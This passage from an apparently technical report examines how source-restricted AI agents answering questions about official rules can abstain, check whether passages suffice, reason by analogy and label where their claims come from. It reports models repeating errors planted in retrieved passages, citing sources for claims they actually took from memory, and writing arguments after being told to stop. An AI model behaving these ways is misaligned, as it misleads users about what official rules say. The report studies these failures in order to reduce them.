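The response format may explain part of the difference. Setiawan's software required a field marked either "answer" or "abstain" in every response, while GPT-4o could reply in free text. Even without any instruction about abstaining, the small models answered fewer than 4% of the questions in five of the six combinations of model and question set. PolicyBench may also have been harder because its remaining facts came from the same policies as the missing one. The studies differ in too many ways to establish the cause, but a compulsory field is easy to add and worth trying.

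The instruction was much less effective against misleading passages. The models still answered 41.6% of the questions paired with them, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, while only 3% were correct. The instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage with a wrong answer passes that check. Telling the models to reason about the passages first lowered the share of questions they answered only to 37.8%.

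An allowlist makes planted errors less likely, but an out-of-date document can mislead the agent in the same way. If the corpus still contains last year's battery rules, which allowed batteries in lofts, and the authority has since banned them there, the agent will find a clear but outdated answer and have no reason to abstain. The operator has to prevent this by keeping the corpus current.

The instruction also made the models withhold some correct answers when the passages did contain the answer. Setiawan put 1,000 questions to each of the three models, for 3,000 attempts in all. The instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions. About 205 of those answers had been wrong and 173 correct, so the instruction lost correct answers in about 6% of attempts and prevented slightly more wrong ones. That is a good trade for a service where a wrong answer is worse than none.

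Setiawan also tried comparing the passages with the model's memory. In one version, the model answered again without passages, and the system abstained if the model was confident in a different answer. In another, a separate model checked whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory. These checks reduced the rate of answers based on misleading passages to 13.3% and 14.0%, respectively, but they also discarded 50% and 31% of the answers the models had got right with good passages and the instruction alone.

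Setiawan offers these checks only to diagnose the problem. They would be especially unsuitable for a source-restricted agent because they let the model's memory override the official text. The memory and the text are most likely to conflict when a rule is new or differs from the rules elsewhere, which is when a user most needs the official version.

### Checking the passages separately

A model instructed to abstain when the passages lack the answer has to judge the passages and write its response in one step. An operator can instead make the judgment a separate step. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) named this approach and defined it precisely in *Sufficient Context*. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the passages. An answer is "plausible" if it could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about someone's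 birthplace must be a place.

A system can apply this definition without knowing the true answer, so the definition works on live questions. But a passage containing a wrong answer can still count as sufficient. A sufficiency check, like Setiawan's instruction, therefore cannot detect misleading or outdated passages.

Under the definition, a reader may combine facts from the passages but may not invent a connection between them. A passage that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient to show where Bob was born, but it becomes sufficient if it adds that all her children were born there. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, a reader can infer that the country is France.

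By this standard, the rules on bedrooms and garages are insufficient for the balcony question, because the resident would have to make the connection to balconies herself.

Joren and colleagues then tested whether a model could apply the definition. People labelled 115 question-passage pairs, many of them difficult because the passage mentioned the right person or thing without answering the question. Given instructions and one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro listed the smaller questions it would have to settle, answered each, and then gave its judgment. It agreed with the human labels 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the worked example.

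The reported error rates imply that the rater accepted 4 of the 53 insufficient contexts and rejected 4 of the 62 sufficient ones. If the sources covered 800 of 1,000 questions and an operator blocked every answer whose context the rater found insufficient, the agent would wrongly decline about 52 of the 800 and let through about 15 of the other 200. When Gemini 1.5 Pro itself decided whether to answer, it abstained on only half of the questions with insufficient context. At that rate, it would answer about 100 of the 200.

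The check would stop about 85 unsupported answers, but also up to 52 supported ones. These figures are rough because the test was small and used general-knowledge questions rather than questions about official rules. A current model might well be a better rater.

Checking a finished answer against the open web is not a good substitute. Foo and colleagues asked a version of Gemini with web search to judge GPT-4o's PolicyBench answers, most of which were incorrect, and it rated 59% of them as factual. Its rejections were correct 99% of the time, so it could catch some errors, but its approval was not enough to justify publishing an answer.

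### Right answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues report that, on three standard test sets, leading models of 2024 correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that came with insufficient context. The researchers therefore don't recommend blocking every answer to such questions.

Models could answer correctly even when the context was rated insufficient, for several reasons. Some questions were yes-or-no or offered only two choices, so a guess would be right about half the time. Sometimes the passages supplied part of the answer and the model knew the rest, or the model guessed correctly what an ambiguous question meant. It could also know the whole answer from training. In a few cases the rater was wrong and the context was sufficient.

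The rate depends heavily on the questions. In the human-labeled set, which was designed to require the passages, the models correctly answered only 8–23% of the questions with insufficient context, wrongly answered 15–40%, and abstained on the rest.

Even a rate of 62% would not justify allowing these answers in a source-restricted service. Joren and colleagues want a model to answer whenever its documents and what it learned in training together give the right result. But an operator that has promised answers from official sources needs the documents themselves to support each answer. Such a service should count a correct answer without that support as a failure, which removes the main objection to blocking it.

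However, some of these answers need only a little ordinary knowledge. In one of Joren and colleagues' examples, the model had to infer that a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Likewise, an agent applying a rule about rooms used for sleeping may need to know that people sleep in the main room of a studio flat. Few residents would object to an answer that relied on this knowledge, but a strict rater might block it. An operator should read a sample of the blocked answers and decide which background knowledge the agent may use.

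Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, uses sufficiency as one of two signals. A smaller model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient, and the answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two to predict whether the answer will be wrong, and the system abstains if the result falls below a threshold like those described in the previous section.

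In the better cases, this method improved accuracy by about 2–10% on the questions the models answered, compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B on one test set when it answered only the questions it was surest of, but the model did not benefit on another set.

In this method, high confidence can outweigh a finding that the context is insufficient. An agent limited to official sources should not allow that. It could block every answer for which the context is insufficient, then apply a confidence threshold to the rest.

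### Training a model to abstain or ask

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with passages. For 400 of the questions whose passages lacked the information needed to answer them, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know". On a test set of multi-step questions, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%, and its correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%.

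The other 1,600 examples may explain this, because they all trained the model to answer. When every training example had an answer, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The "I don't know" examples only partly reversed that.

Baidya (2026), in *PassiveQA*, got better results from a version of the same model by training it to choose between answering, asking the user for a missing detail, and abstaining. For example, an employee might ask whether she is entitled to redundancy pay. The law grants it after two years' service, so the system should ask how long she has worked there rather than just quote the rule.

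The training used 9,000 examples, drawn from sources that included government policies and contracts, and showed the model which facts were known and which were missing. Afterwards, the model abstained in 58.1% of the cases where it should have, compared with 13.3% for Baidya's strongest system without the training. The two figures come from different test samples, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

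Baidya improved the search, reordered the results and had the model review its own decision, but the model chose the right action no more often than before. Its rate of unsupported answers rose from 42.7% to 51.7%, perhaps because the better passages looked more convincing.

As with GOV.UK Chat's clarifying questions, asking helps only when the user has the missing information. If the rules don't mention balconies, nothing the resident tells the agent can supply the answer, and asking a series of questions would only delay telling them that the rules don't cover it.

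Most operators use commercial models that they can't retrain so freely. But Baidya's trained model only chooses the action, and separate components write the reply. An operator could try putting a similar small model in front of a commercial one, after measuring how many answerable questions the small model declines.

### Limiting the search

An agent that finds nothing can keep searching, and each search brings more passages that it might mistake for an answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions were about unknown facts, such as the winner of a future World Cup, had a false premise, or left out an essential detail.

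Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of this decline came from Hermes 3 3B, a small model whose rate fell from 61% to 28%. The rates of the other eight fell by an average of two or three percentage points, though one of them improved slightly.

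Xie and colleagues also varied how many searches one model, o4-mini, could make. Its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at about seven and then levelled off, while it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones. Raising reasoning effort from low to high improved accuracy on answerable questions by only half a percentage point, lowered correct abstention by about one point, and nearly tripled the computation used per correct response.

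An agent that may answer only from its sources needs search, but its operator can limit the number of searches. The limit should not be too low, because when a search misses an answer that is in the sources, a third or fourth attempt in different words may find it. By contrast, no search could answer most of Xie and colleagues' unanswerable questions. The results for o4-mini suggest trying a limit of around seven, although the best number will depend on the corpus and the model.

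Models also abstained much more often when the search returned a passage stating that the answer was unknown or that the question was mistaken. An operator could therefore add a page to the corpus that lists what the rules don't cover. If the fire authority confirms that it has no rule on balconies, for example, a dated note saying so would give the agent something to find and cite. The authority should write or approve the note, since otherwise the agent would be presenting the operator's opinion as official.

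### What each remedy costs

The studies used different models and questions, so the figures below show the rough size of each cost rather than an exact ranking.

| Remedy | Effect on unsupported or wrong answers | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain (Setiawan) | Answers to questions with misleading passages fell from 58% to 42% | About 6% of attempts |
| Instruction to reason first as well (Setiawan) | Fell further, from 42% to 38% | 5% of those correct with the simple instruction |
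| Comparing answers with and without passages (Setiawan) | Fell from 42% to 13% | 50% of those correct with the simple instruction |
| Checking passages against the model's memory (Setiawan) | Fell from 42% to 14% | 31% of those correct with the simple instruction |
| Blocking answers with insufficient context (Joren and colleagues) | The rater let through 4 of 53 insufficient contexts | Up to 4 of 62 with sufficient context |
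| "I don't know" training (Joren and colleagues) | Wrong answers increased | 5 to 6 per 100 questions |
| Removing search (Xie and colleagues) | Correct abstention rose from 48% to 55% | 13 per 100 answerable questions |

An operator should probably start with a strict instruction and a required choice between answering and abstaining, which take almost no effort to set up. If the agent still answers too many questions that its sources don't cover, a separate sufficiency check looks like the best addition. It needs an extra model call for each question, but it loses far fewer correct answers than the checks against memory. It also tests whether the sources contain enough to answer the question, which matches what a source-restricted service has promised.

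The operator can measure both kinds of error on its own documents by combining leave-one-out with Itai and colleagues' paired questions. It would ask each question once with the relevant fact in the corpus and once with that fact removed. Abstentions in the first run are over-abstentions, unless retrieval failed to find the fact, and answers in the second run are unsupported. Two hundred questions would be enough for a useful estimate. If the agent answered 20 of them with the facts removed, its true rate of unsupported answers would probably be between about 6% and 15%.

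## When may an agent reason by analogy from what the sources do say?

An agent with a strict sufficiency check will decline to answer the balcony question, because nothing in the fire authority's rules connects balconies with the places those rules cover. A fire inspector would probably go further and consider why the authority treats garages differently from bedrooms, and whether the same reasons apply to the resident's balcony. Lawyers and officials often reason by analogy like this when their texts leave something out.

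An agent that reasoned by analogy could use relevant material that doesn't quite answer the question. But the agent, not the authority, would then be choosing which rule to extend.

### A settled case, an unsettled case and a reason

An argument by analogy concludes that the outcome of a settled case holds for an unsettled one because the two share some features. It also needs a reason why the shared features matter.

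The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of how little a list of similarities can prove. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants. The similarities were real, but few of them help explain why Earth has life.

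The same entry describes three British court cases in which the reason behind the rule mattered more than overall resemblance. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and she had no chance to examine the contents first. In 1941 a court extended this principle to engineers whose careless repair had made a lift collapse. But the principle did not help a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, so a judge who went by overall resemblance would have wrongly treated the crane case like the lift case.

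In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as a table with one column for each case. Horizontal relations connect matching features of the two cases, while vertical relations connect the features of one case to its outcome. She accepted a scientific analogy only if people could recognise the similarities before anyone drew the analogy, the similar features were causally linked to the outcome, and the cases had no known difference in anything essential to that link.

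According to *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme*, the philosopher Paul Bartha thought Hesse's theory still relied too much on horizontal relations and on vague ideas of what makes an analogy good. His own "articulation model" focuses on vertical relations. It requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the settled case, and reason to think the same connection could hold in the unsettled case.

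In a rulebook, that connection is usually a purpose rather than a physical cause. The comparison with a balcony is good if the authority's reason for forbidding batteries in bedrooms also applies to balconies.

The economist John Maynard Keynes divided the features in an analogy into known similarities, known differences, and a "neutral" group, where it is not yet known whether the second case matches the first. An agent can use the neutral group to decide what to ask. If it doesn't know whether the resident's balcony opens off a bedroom or a kitchen, it can ask her.

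### Rules, precedents and stronger cases

An agent doesn't need an analogy if a general rule already covers the case. Suppose the rules forbid batteries in any room where someone sleeps, and a resident's son sleeps on the enclosed balcony in summer. The agent has to decide whether the balcony counts as a room, but doesn't have to compare it with a garage or a bedroom.

An a fortiori argument, from the Latin for "with stronger reason", extends a rule to a case where the reason for it applies even more strongly. If the rules forbid a battery in a cupboard that opens onto a shared stairwell because smoke would fill the stairs, they surely forbid one on the stairs themselves. This is safer than an ordinary analogy because it doesn't require weighing similarities against differences, but the agent still has to identify the reason for the rule correctly. An authority may allow a large battery in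 a garage only because a qualified electrician has to install it, so the agent can't conclude that a small one is allowed just because it is smaller.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes precedent, which means following an earlier decision because the two cases are the same, from analogy, which means following it because they are similar. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* adds that a precedent binds even a judge who disagrees with it, whereas someone drawing an analogy picks one comparison from several to help make a good decision. An agent can report the authority's ruling on an identical balcony in the flat next door, but if it picks the garage rule as the best comparison, it is making a judgment that the authority did not make.

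### How courts deal with gaps

French judges must decide a case even when the law does not clearly answer it, because someone has to settle the parties' dispute. Since 1804, Article 4 of the Civil Code has exposed judges to prosecution for denial of justice if they refuse to rule because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient.

Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, in force since 1912, sets out the steps a judge follows to decide a question. The judge first looks for a provision that covers the question by its wording or interpretation and, if there is none, turns to customary law. If that doesn't help either, the judge applies the rule he or she would make as a legislator, guided by established scholarship and case law.

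A court that must decide a case does not always have to invent a rule to do so. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a court facing a gap may reason from related provisions or general principles, or simply dismiss the claim. Dismissal can be better when the claimant wants the court to impose an obligation on someone, because people cannot plan around obligations that no clear rule states.

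International lawyers disagree about whether a court may declare that the law gives no answer, a finding known as *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). Hersch Lauterpacht argued that international law forbids such findings, and Julius Stone disputed this. The question arose in 1996, when the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and by the president's casting vote the court stated that it could not conclude definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected that this was a *non liquet*. Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended it, partly because the court was giving advice, not settling a dispute. He thought that a court in this role should point out a gap in the law without trying to fill it.

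Criminal courts have the least freedom to use analogy, at least against the accused. People should be able to find out what is a crime before they act, and a judge who may reason from similar offences can make almost anything punishable. In 1899 Germany's Imperial Court refused to treat tapping an electricity supply as theft, because the law defined theft as taking a "thing" and the court did not think electricity was one. Tapping electricity was obviously similar to stealing coal or gas, but the court left parliament to fill the gap, and parliament passed a special law the next year. In 1935 the Nazi government let judges use analogy to punish acts that offended "sound popular feeling", and the Allies repealed that provision after the war. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court now forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

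### What can an agent borrow from a judge?

Unlike a judge, an agent has no duty to decide the matter and no power to settle it. Article 4 protects people who have nowhere else to go, but the resident can phone the fire authority. She could rely on a judge's ruling that her balcony should count as a garage unless a higher court reversed it, but if an agent reached the same conclusion by the same reasoning, an inspector could still order her to remove the battery the next day.

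One might reply that an agent is more like a lawyer than a judge. Lawyers have no power to settle anything either, yet they draw analogies all day and tell clients what a court would probably decide. I.e. the resident might want a forecast, not a ruling. This seems right to me as far as it goes, and it suggests how an agent should understand its own analogies:

 as predictions of what the authority would decide. But a lawyer gives the forecast as a personal opinion, answers for it professionally, and has not promised the client that every word comes from official sources.

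An agent can use some of the judges' methods. It can follow the Swiss order and try to interpret the existing text before concluding that there is a gap. It can also state openly that the rules leave the matter undecided, which French judges may not do. Vereshchetin's argument fits an agent well because an agent only gives advice.

The limit on analogy in criminal law also partly applies here. If no rule covers the resident's balcony, an agent should not tell her that she would be breaking the rules. But the criminal courts' preference for leniency would be dangerous here, because wrongly giving her permission could lead to a fire.

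Article 5 of the French Civil Code forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case, so each decision formally binds only the parties. An agent that applies the same analogy to every resident with a balcony comes close to making a general rule that the authority has not considered.

### Wikipedia's stricter rule

Wikipedia is much stricter than any of these courts. Its policy against original research forbids editors to combine sources to reach or imply a conclusion that none of them states. If one source states *A* and another states *B*, an editor may not write "therefore *C*" unless a reliable source has already made that argument about the subject. One of the policy's examples puts the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace next to the number of wars since it was founded. Both facts could be well sourced, but together they suggest that the organisation has failed, which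 neither source states.

The policy suits Wikipedia because anyone can edit it, often anonymously, and readers can't judge an editor's expertise. But they can check whether a source contains a claim. Editors can settle arguments the same way, without deciding whose reasoning is better. Most of this applies to an agent too. A resident can compare a quoted rule with the official page in a minute, but she would need to understand fire safety to check an analogy.

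However, the policy excludes some conclusions that hardly anyone would dispute. It allows routine arithmetic, so an agent that followed it could work out that a balcony 1.5 metres wide leaves no room for a battery that must stand a metre from both side walls. But the agent might not be able to apply a rule about shared stairwells to a particular building if no source mentioned that building. Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context is less strict, because it lets a reader combine facts as long as the reader doesn't invent the connection between them.

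An encyclopedia can also leave out a subject without anyone noticing, but the resident has asked a question and has to do something about her battery. If the agent mentioned neither the garage rule nor the bedroom rule to avoid implying a conclusion, she would know less than if she had read the rules herself. Wikipedia's policy is therefore a good default for what an agent presents as official, but it shouldn't apply to everything the agent tells her.

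### Is a balcony more like a garage or a bedroom?

Suppose the rules allow a battery in a garage separated from the home by a fire-resisting wall, but forbid one in a bedroom. The resident lives in a flat, and an ordinary glass door separates her enclosed balcony from her bedroom.

| Feature of her balcony | Shared with the garage? | Shared with the bedroom? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sleeps there | Yes | No |
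| She uses it mainly for storage | Yes | No |
| It gets nearly as hot and cold as outdoors | Yes | No |
| Smoke could pass easily into the rest of the home | No | Yes |
| Neighbours live directly above and below | No | Yes |
| A fire at its door could trap someone inside | No | Yes |

The garage comparison suggests that she may install the battery, while the bedroom comparison suggests she may not. Three features support each, but the count means nothing because anyone could change it by adding a row about concrete floors or curtains.

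A stated purpose could decide between the comparisons. If the rules explain that the authority bans batteries from bedrooms because smoke could overcome people in their sleep, the fourth row matters most. Only a glass door separates her balcony from her bed, so the bedroom is the better comparison, even though nobody sleeps on the balcony. The garage comparison fails even without a stated purpose, because the rules allow garage batteries only behind a fire-resisting wall.

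But the authority might instead have given as its reason for banning batteries from bedrooms that bedding catches fire easily. A bare balcony with a tiled floor is not much like a bedroom in that respect, so the bedroom rule would give no reason to forbid the battery. The missing fire-resisting wall would still be a reason not to rely on the garage rule.

An agent that compares the balcony with only two places could also miss the best comparison. Suppose the rules forbid batteries in lofts because lofts overheat in summer. A south-facing glazed balcony may overheat too, so the loft rule could count against the battery even if the bedroom rule did not. The Stanford encyclopedia's entry on analogy lists a clearly superior rival analogy among the things that can defeat an argument of this kind, so an agent has to check every place the rules cover.

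If the rules give no reasons, the agent can only guess at the reasons from what the model learned in training. Its answer would cite the bedroom rule, but it would be relying on that guess to extend the rule to the balcony. Legal theory offers little help with that step. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein acknowledges that a theory of analogy has to explain which similarities matter, but never fully explains it. The agent would do better to give the resident the garage and bedroom rules and tell her that they support different answers.

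### HYPO and arguments from cases

In the 1980s, Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO, one of the first computer programs to argue from precedents. It dealt with American trade secret law, in which a company might sue a former employee for taking a secret formula to a rival. HYPO described each case by its factors, which are typical facts that favour one side. For example, the company's security measures favour the plaintiff, and its disclosure of the secret in negotiations favours the defendant.

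HYPO's arguments had three steps. The plaintiff cited a precedent that a plaintiff had won and pointed to the factors it shared with the current case. The defendant then pointed out differences between the two cases and cited a precedent that favoured the defence. Finally, the plaintiff explained how the defendant's precedent differed from the current case.

A later program, CATO, arranged the factors in a hierarchy, with specific facts at the bottom and broader legal concerns above them. The hierarchy helped determine whether a difference between two cases mattered. For example, if a precedent involved a confidentiality agreement and the current case did not, the plaintiff could reply that other facts also showed the defendant knew the information was secret.

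The balcony differs from the garage in that it lacks a fire-resisting wall. A sprinkler might make that difference less important if the authority is concerned about the spread of fire, but not if it is concerned about smoke. People had to enter the factors and the hierarchy into these programs by hand, which was slow but let anyone see why a program treated a difference as important.

### How well do language models compare cases?

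Language models can draw analogies without that preparation, and researchers have used the older programs' methods to test them. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on writing three-step arguments about invented trade secret cases, using a standard list of 26 factors. When the cases had enough in common, the models were over 90% accurate in avoiding made-up factors, though they often left out relevant ones. In another test, the current case shared no factors with the precedents. The models had instructions to stop if this happened, but most wrote an argument anyway.

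A second study by the same group, *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), tested whether models could tell which differences matter. It used 253 pairs of cases for each of three tasks, with four factors in each case, and gave the models CATO's hierarchy where they needed it. A program worked out the correct answers from fixed rules. A difference counted as significant if it left a gap in the argument that no other fact in the case could fill.

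| Task | Five reasoning models | One model without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List every difference that weakens the analogy | 100% | 100% |
| Judge whether one difference can be played up or down | 65–92% | 30% |
| Find every significant difference | 11–34% | 0% |

The last task gave credit only when a model found the exact set of significant differences. One model overlooked a fact that supported the same legal issue by another route, so it treated a minor difference as decisive. These were models from 2025, and today's are much stronger. But someone who checks an agent's analogies by reading them can miss this kind of error, because a list of differences can be complete and accurate even when the model has weighed them wrongly.

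Models also tend to accept a similar authority when the right one is missing. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave models 5,314 passages from American court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and asked them to choose what the earlier case had decided from several options. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct option with a similarly worded one from another case, so that the right choice was "none". Six text-generating models still chose a wrong option in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of these passages.

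This test was about missing authority, not analogy, and most of the models were small, cheap, and run on low reasoning settings. Even so, an agent that makes this mistake could cite the garage rule as if it covered balconies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls such a source a "near-miss authority" and recommends that a system not treat a source as support merely because it is on the right topic.

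A second model can catch some of these errors. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the system accepted Gemini's choice only if a decision model agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages, with almost no loss of correct answers. But the share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

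The most favourable evidence comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked people and models to choose the outcome from four options. Members of the public were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59% and six leading models 88%. On 119 other contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, the models were right 87% of the time.

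This suggests that a document can reveal much about what its drafters would have written on a point it omits. The same may be true of a fire authority's rules, if the authority drafts them consistently. However, Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. When they withheld the three original contracts and gave only the titles, the models still got 68% right. An agent's analogy might likewise depend more on the model's general knowledge of battery rules than on the rules it cites.

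The models were also right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, but only 60% when it reversed the default. With the payoffs from the section on abstention, a flagged answer was worth giving only if it was more than about 77% likely to be right, so it would be worth giving for the first kind of clause but not the second. An agent can't tell in advance which kind it is dealing with. Asking a second model may not help, because all six models got the same five contracts wrong and chose the same wrong answer on two of them.

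There was also always an actual hidden clause to recover. Arbel and Hoffman write that their results reveal little about gaps that the parties wanted to leave open or could not agree how to fill. If the fire authority has never considered balconies, or its officials disagree about them, a model can still predict a rule, but there is no hidden text for the prediction to match.

### When is an analogy defensible?

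Before drawing an analogy, an agent should have good grounds for thinking that the rules contain no answer. It doesn't need proof, which arguably no search could provide. An agent that has read the whole of a short, current rulebook can meet this condition.

The sources should also state the purpose that connects the shared features to the outcome. Many rulebooks give no reasons, so this condition would stop an agent from drawing some analogies that an experienced inspector would draw correctly. But the inspector may know from colleagues why the authority adopted the bedroom rule, while the agent has to guess. An operator who finds the condition too restrictive can ask the authority to publish a sentence of explanation with each rule, which would also help human readers.

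An agent should look for comparisons that point the other way, and draw no conclusion if the stated purposes don't decide between them. It need only consider comparisons supported by a stated purpose, because a determined critic can always find another one and the agent would never reach a conclusion. For example, the loft rule is worth considering if the authority was worried about heat and the balcony gets hot, but not merely because lofts and balconies both hold old suitcases. Since models have been poor at judging which differences matter, the operator could have a separate model generate arguments for the opposite answer, as HYPO did for the defendant.

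The more harm a mistake could do, the less the agent should conclude from an analogy. It can use an analogy to advise caution, but not to tell the resident that a battery is allowed when a mistake could start a fire. Nor should it tell her that a battery is forbidden, because only the authority can forbid it. She may still treat a warning as a ban and give up a battery that the authority would have accepted. The agent can reduce that risk by naming the fact behind the warning, such as the glass door, so that she can ask the authority about it or change it. The agent can be bolder when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to correct, as with which form to use to register the battery.

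Finally, the agent should offer the analogy only if the operator's promise to users allows inferred claims, and should present it as its own prediction of what the authority would decide. Even a clearly labelled prediction could become an unofficial rule once thousands of residents have received it and installers begin repeating it, so the operator should send each recurring analogy to the authority for a decision. If the authority then publishes a rule on balconies, the agent should drop the analogy at once, even if the rule seems inconsistent with the purpose the analogy relied on.

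## What should a flagged answer tell the reader?

Suppose the agent tells the resident, "You may not put a battery in a bedroom or on a balcony that opens onto one," and links to the fire authority's bedroom rule. The agent extended that rule to balconies by analogy, and even if the analogy is sound, the link makes it look official.

A flagged answer should prevent this by showing where each claim came from and how the agent derived it. One note at the end of the answer can't do that, because a single sentence may combine an official rule with a guess. *PaperTrail* (2026), for example, presents a tool that splits answers to scholarly questions into separate claims and shows the evidence for each.

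### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a test for whether a source supports a claim. A statement is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a passage with it and an ordinary reader would agree that, according to the passage, the statement is true.

In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes because it follows from the passage, even though the reader has to subtract the dates. "He was 25" makes sense only if the conversation shows who "he" is and what date is meant. Annotators decide whether a statement is clear before they see the source, because they may otherwise use the source to fill in whatever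 the statement leaves out.

A statement fails the test if its wording misleads, if it omits important context, or if it changes even a small detail. Annotators found that only 54% of the highlights that journalists wrote for their own news articles were fully attributable to the article, compared with 99% of summaries that software copied from the text. An agent reporting a rule should therefore stay close to the rule's wording.

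Five trained annotators judged each example, and pairs of them agreed on attribution 88–92% of the time, depending on the task. They agreed less often with two of the paper's co-authors (78% on conversational questions and 86% on summaries), who were usually stricter when the wording was vague. An operator could probably train reviewers to apply the test consistently.

Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a faithful report of the CDC's altered page would pass.

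### What records of origin can show

*PROV-DM*, from the web standards consortium W3C, provides a vocabulary for recording how something came about. Entities are things, such as a document or an answer, and activities are what people or programs do with them, such as searching or editing. Agents, a broader category than AI agents, are responsible for both. Derivations link an entity to the earlier entities it came from.

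For the balcony claim, the entities are the bedroom rule and the agent's sentence, and the activity is the comparison that produced the sentence from the rule. The fire authority is responsible for the rule, and the operator is responsible for the comparison. Few residents would want to read this record, but the answer needs to tell them that someone other than the fire authority drew the conclusion.

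Content Credentials, a technology from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attach a signed record to a file. The record can show when somebody made or edited the file, what tools they used, and whether they used AI. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. If the fire authority signed its battery rules, an agent could confirm that its copy came from the authority and that nobody had changed it since.

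That would protect the resident from a doctored rulebook but not from an agent that misread a genuine one. C2PA itself warns that provenance information alone cannot show that content is true. Valid credentials on the rules also cannot show that a clause about bedrooms supports a claim about balconies. A superseded edition would still pass the check, as would a wrong answer if the operator signed the agent's answers.

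A citation can also misrepresent where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested six small open models by changing a fact, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. If a model still gave the original fact, it had answered from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, at least 89% of these claims carried a citation even though the passages now contradicted them.

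A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at spotting claims that came from memory instead of the cited passage. Simply checking whether the claim's date or figure appears in the passage would have worked better. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory would have passed this check, while 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages would have. An operator could block any number or date that doesn't appear in the cited passage, unless the answer shows how the agent calculated it.

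This would not catch a model that produced the right figure from its training and then found a passage that agreed with it. Abbas and colleagues count such a citation as unfaithful, because the model did not use the passage to produce the claim. That hardly matters to someone asking about official rules. If the clause contains the figure, the answer is right about the rule, however the model arrived at it.

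People also seem to find it harder to judge where an answer came from than whether the sources support it. Three annotators who tried to tell whether an answer came from the passages or from memory agreed with one another only 75–81% of the time. Labels should therefore describe what the sources support, which a reader can check.

### Four labels for claims

Four labels would cover most of what a flagged answer contains.

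| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in the source | The claim passes the "according to" test without any calculation or added fact | "You may not put a battery in a bedroom." |
| Follows from the source | The source does not state the claim, but it must be true if the source and the facts the user gave are true | "Your battery needs 2.6 metres of wall," because it is 60 cm wide and the rules require a metre of clearance on each side |
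| Inferred by analogy | The claim extends a rule to a case it does not cover, for a reason the source gives | "The authority may also object to a battery on your balcony, because smoke could reach your bedroom." |
| From outside the permitted sources | The claim depends on a fact that neither the sources nor the user supplied | "Batteries store less energy in cold weather." |

A reviewer should take one claim at a time, splitting sentences that contain more than one, and work down the table until a label fits. If two labels seem reasonable, the lower one is safer. An analogy that depends on the model's guess about why the authority made a rule belongs in the last row, because that reason isn't in the source.

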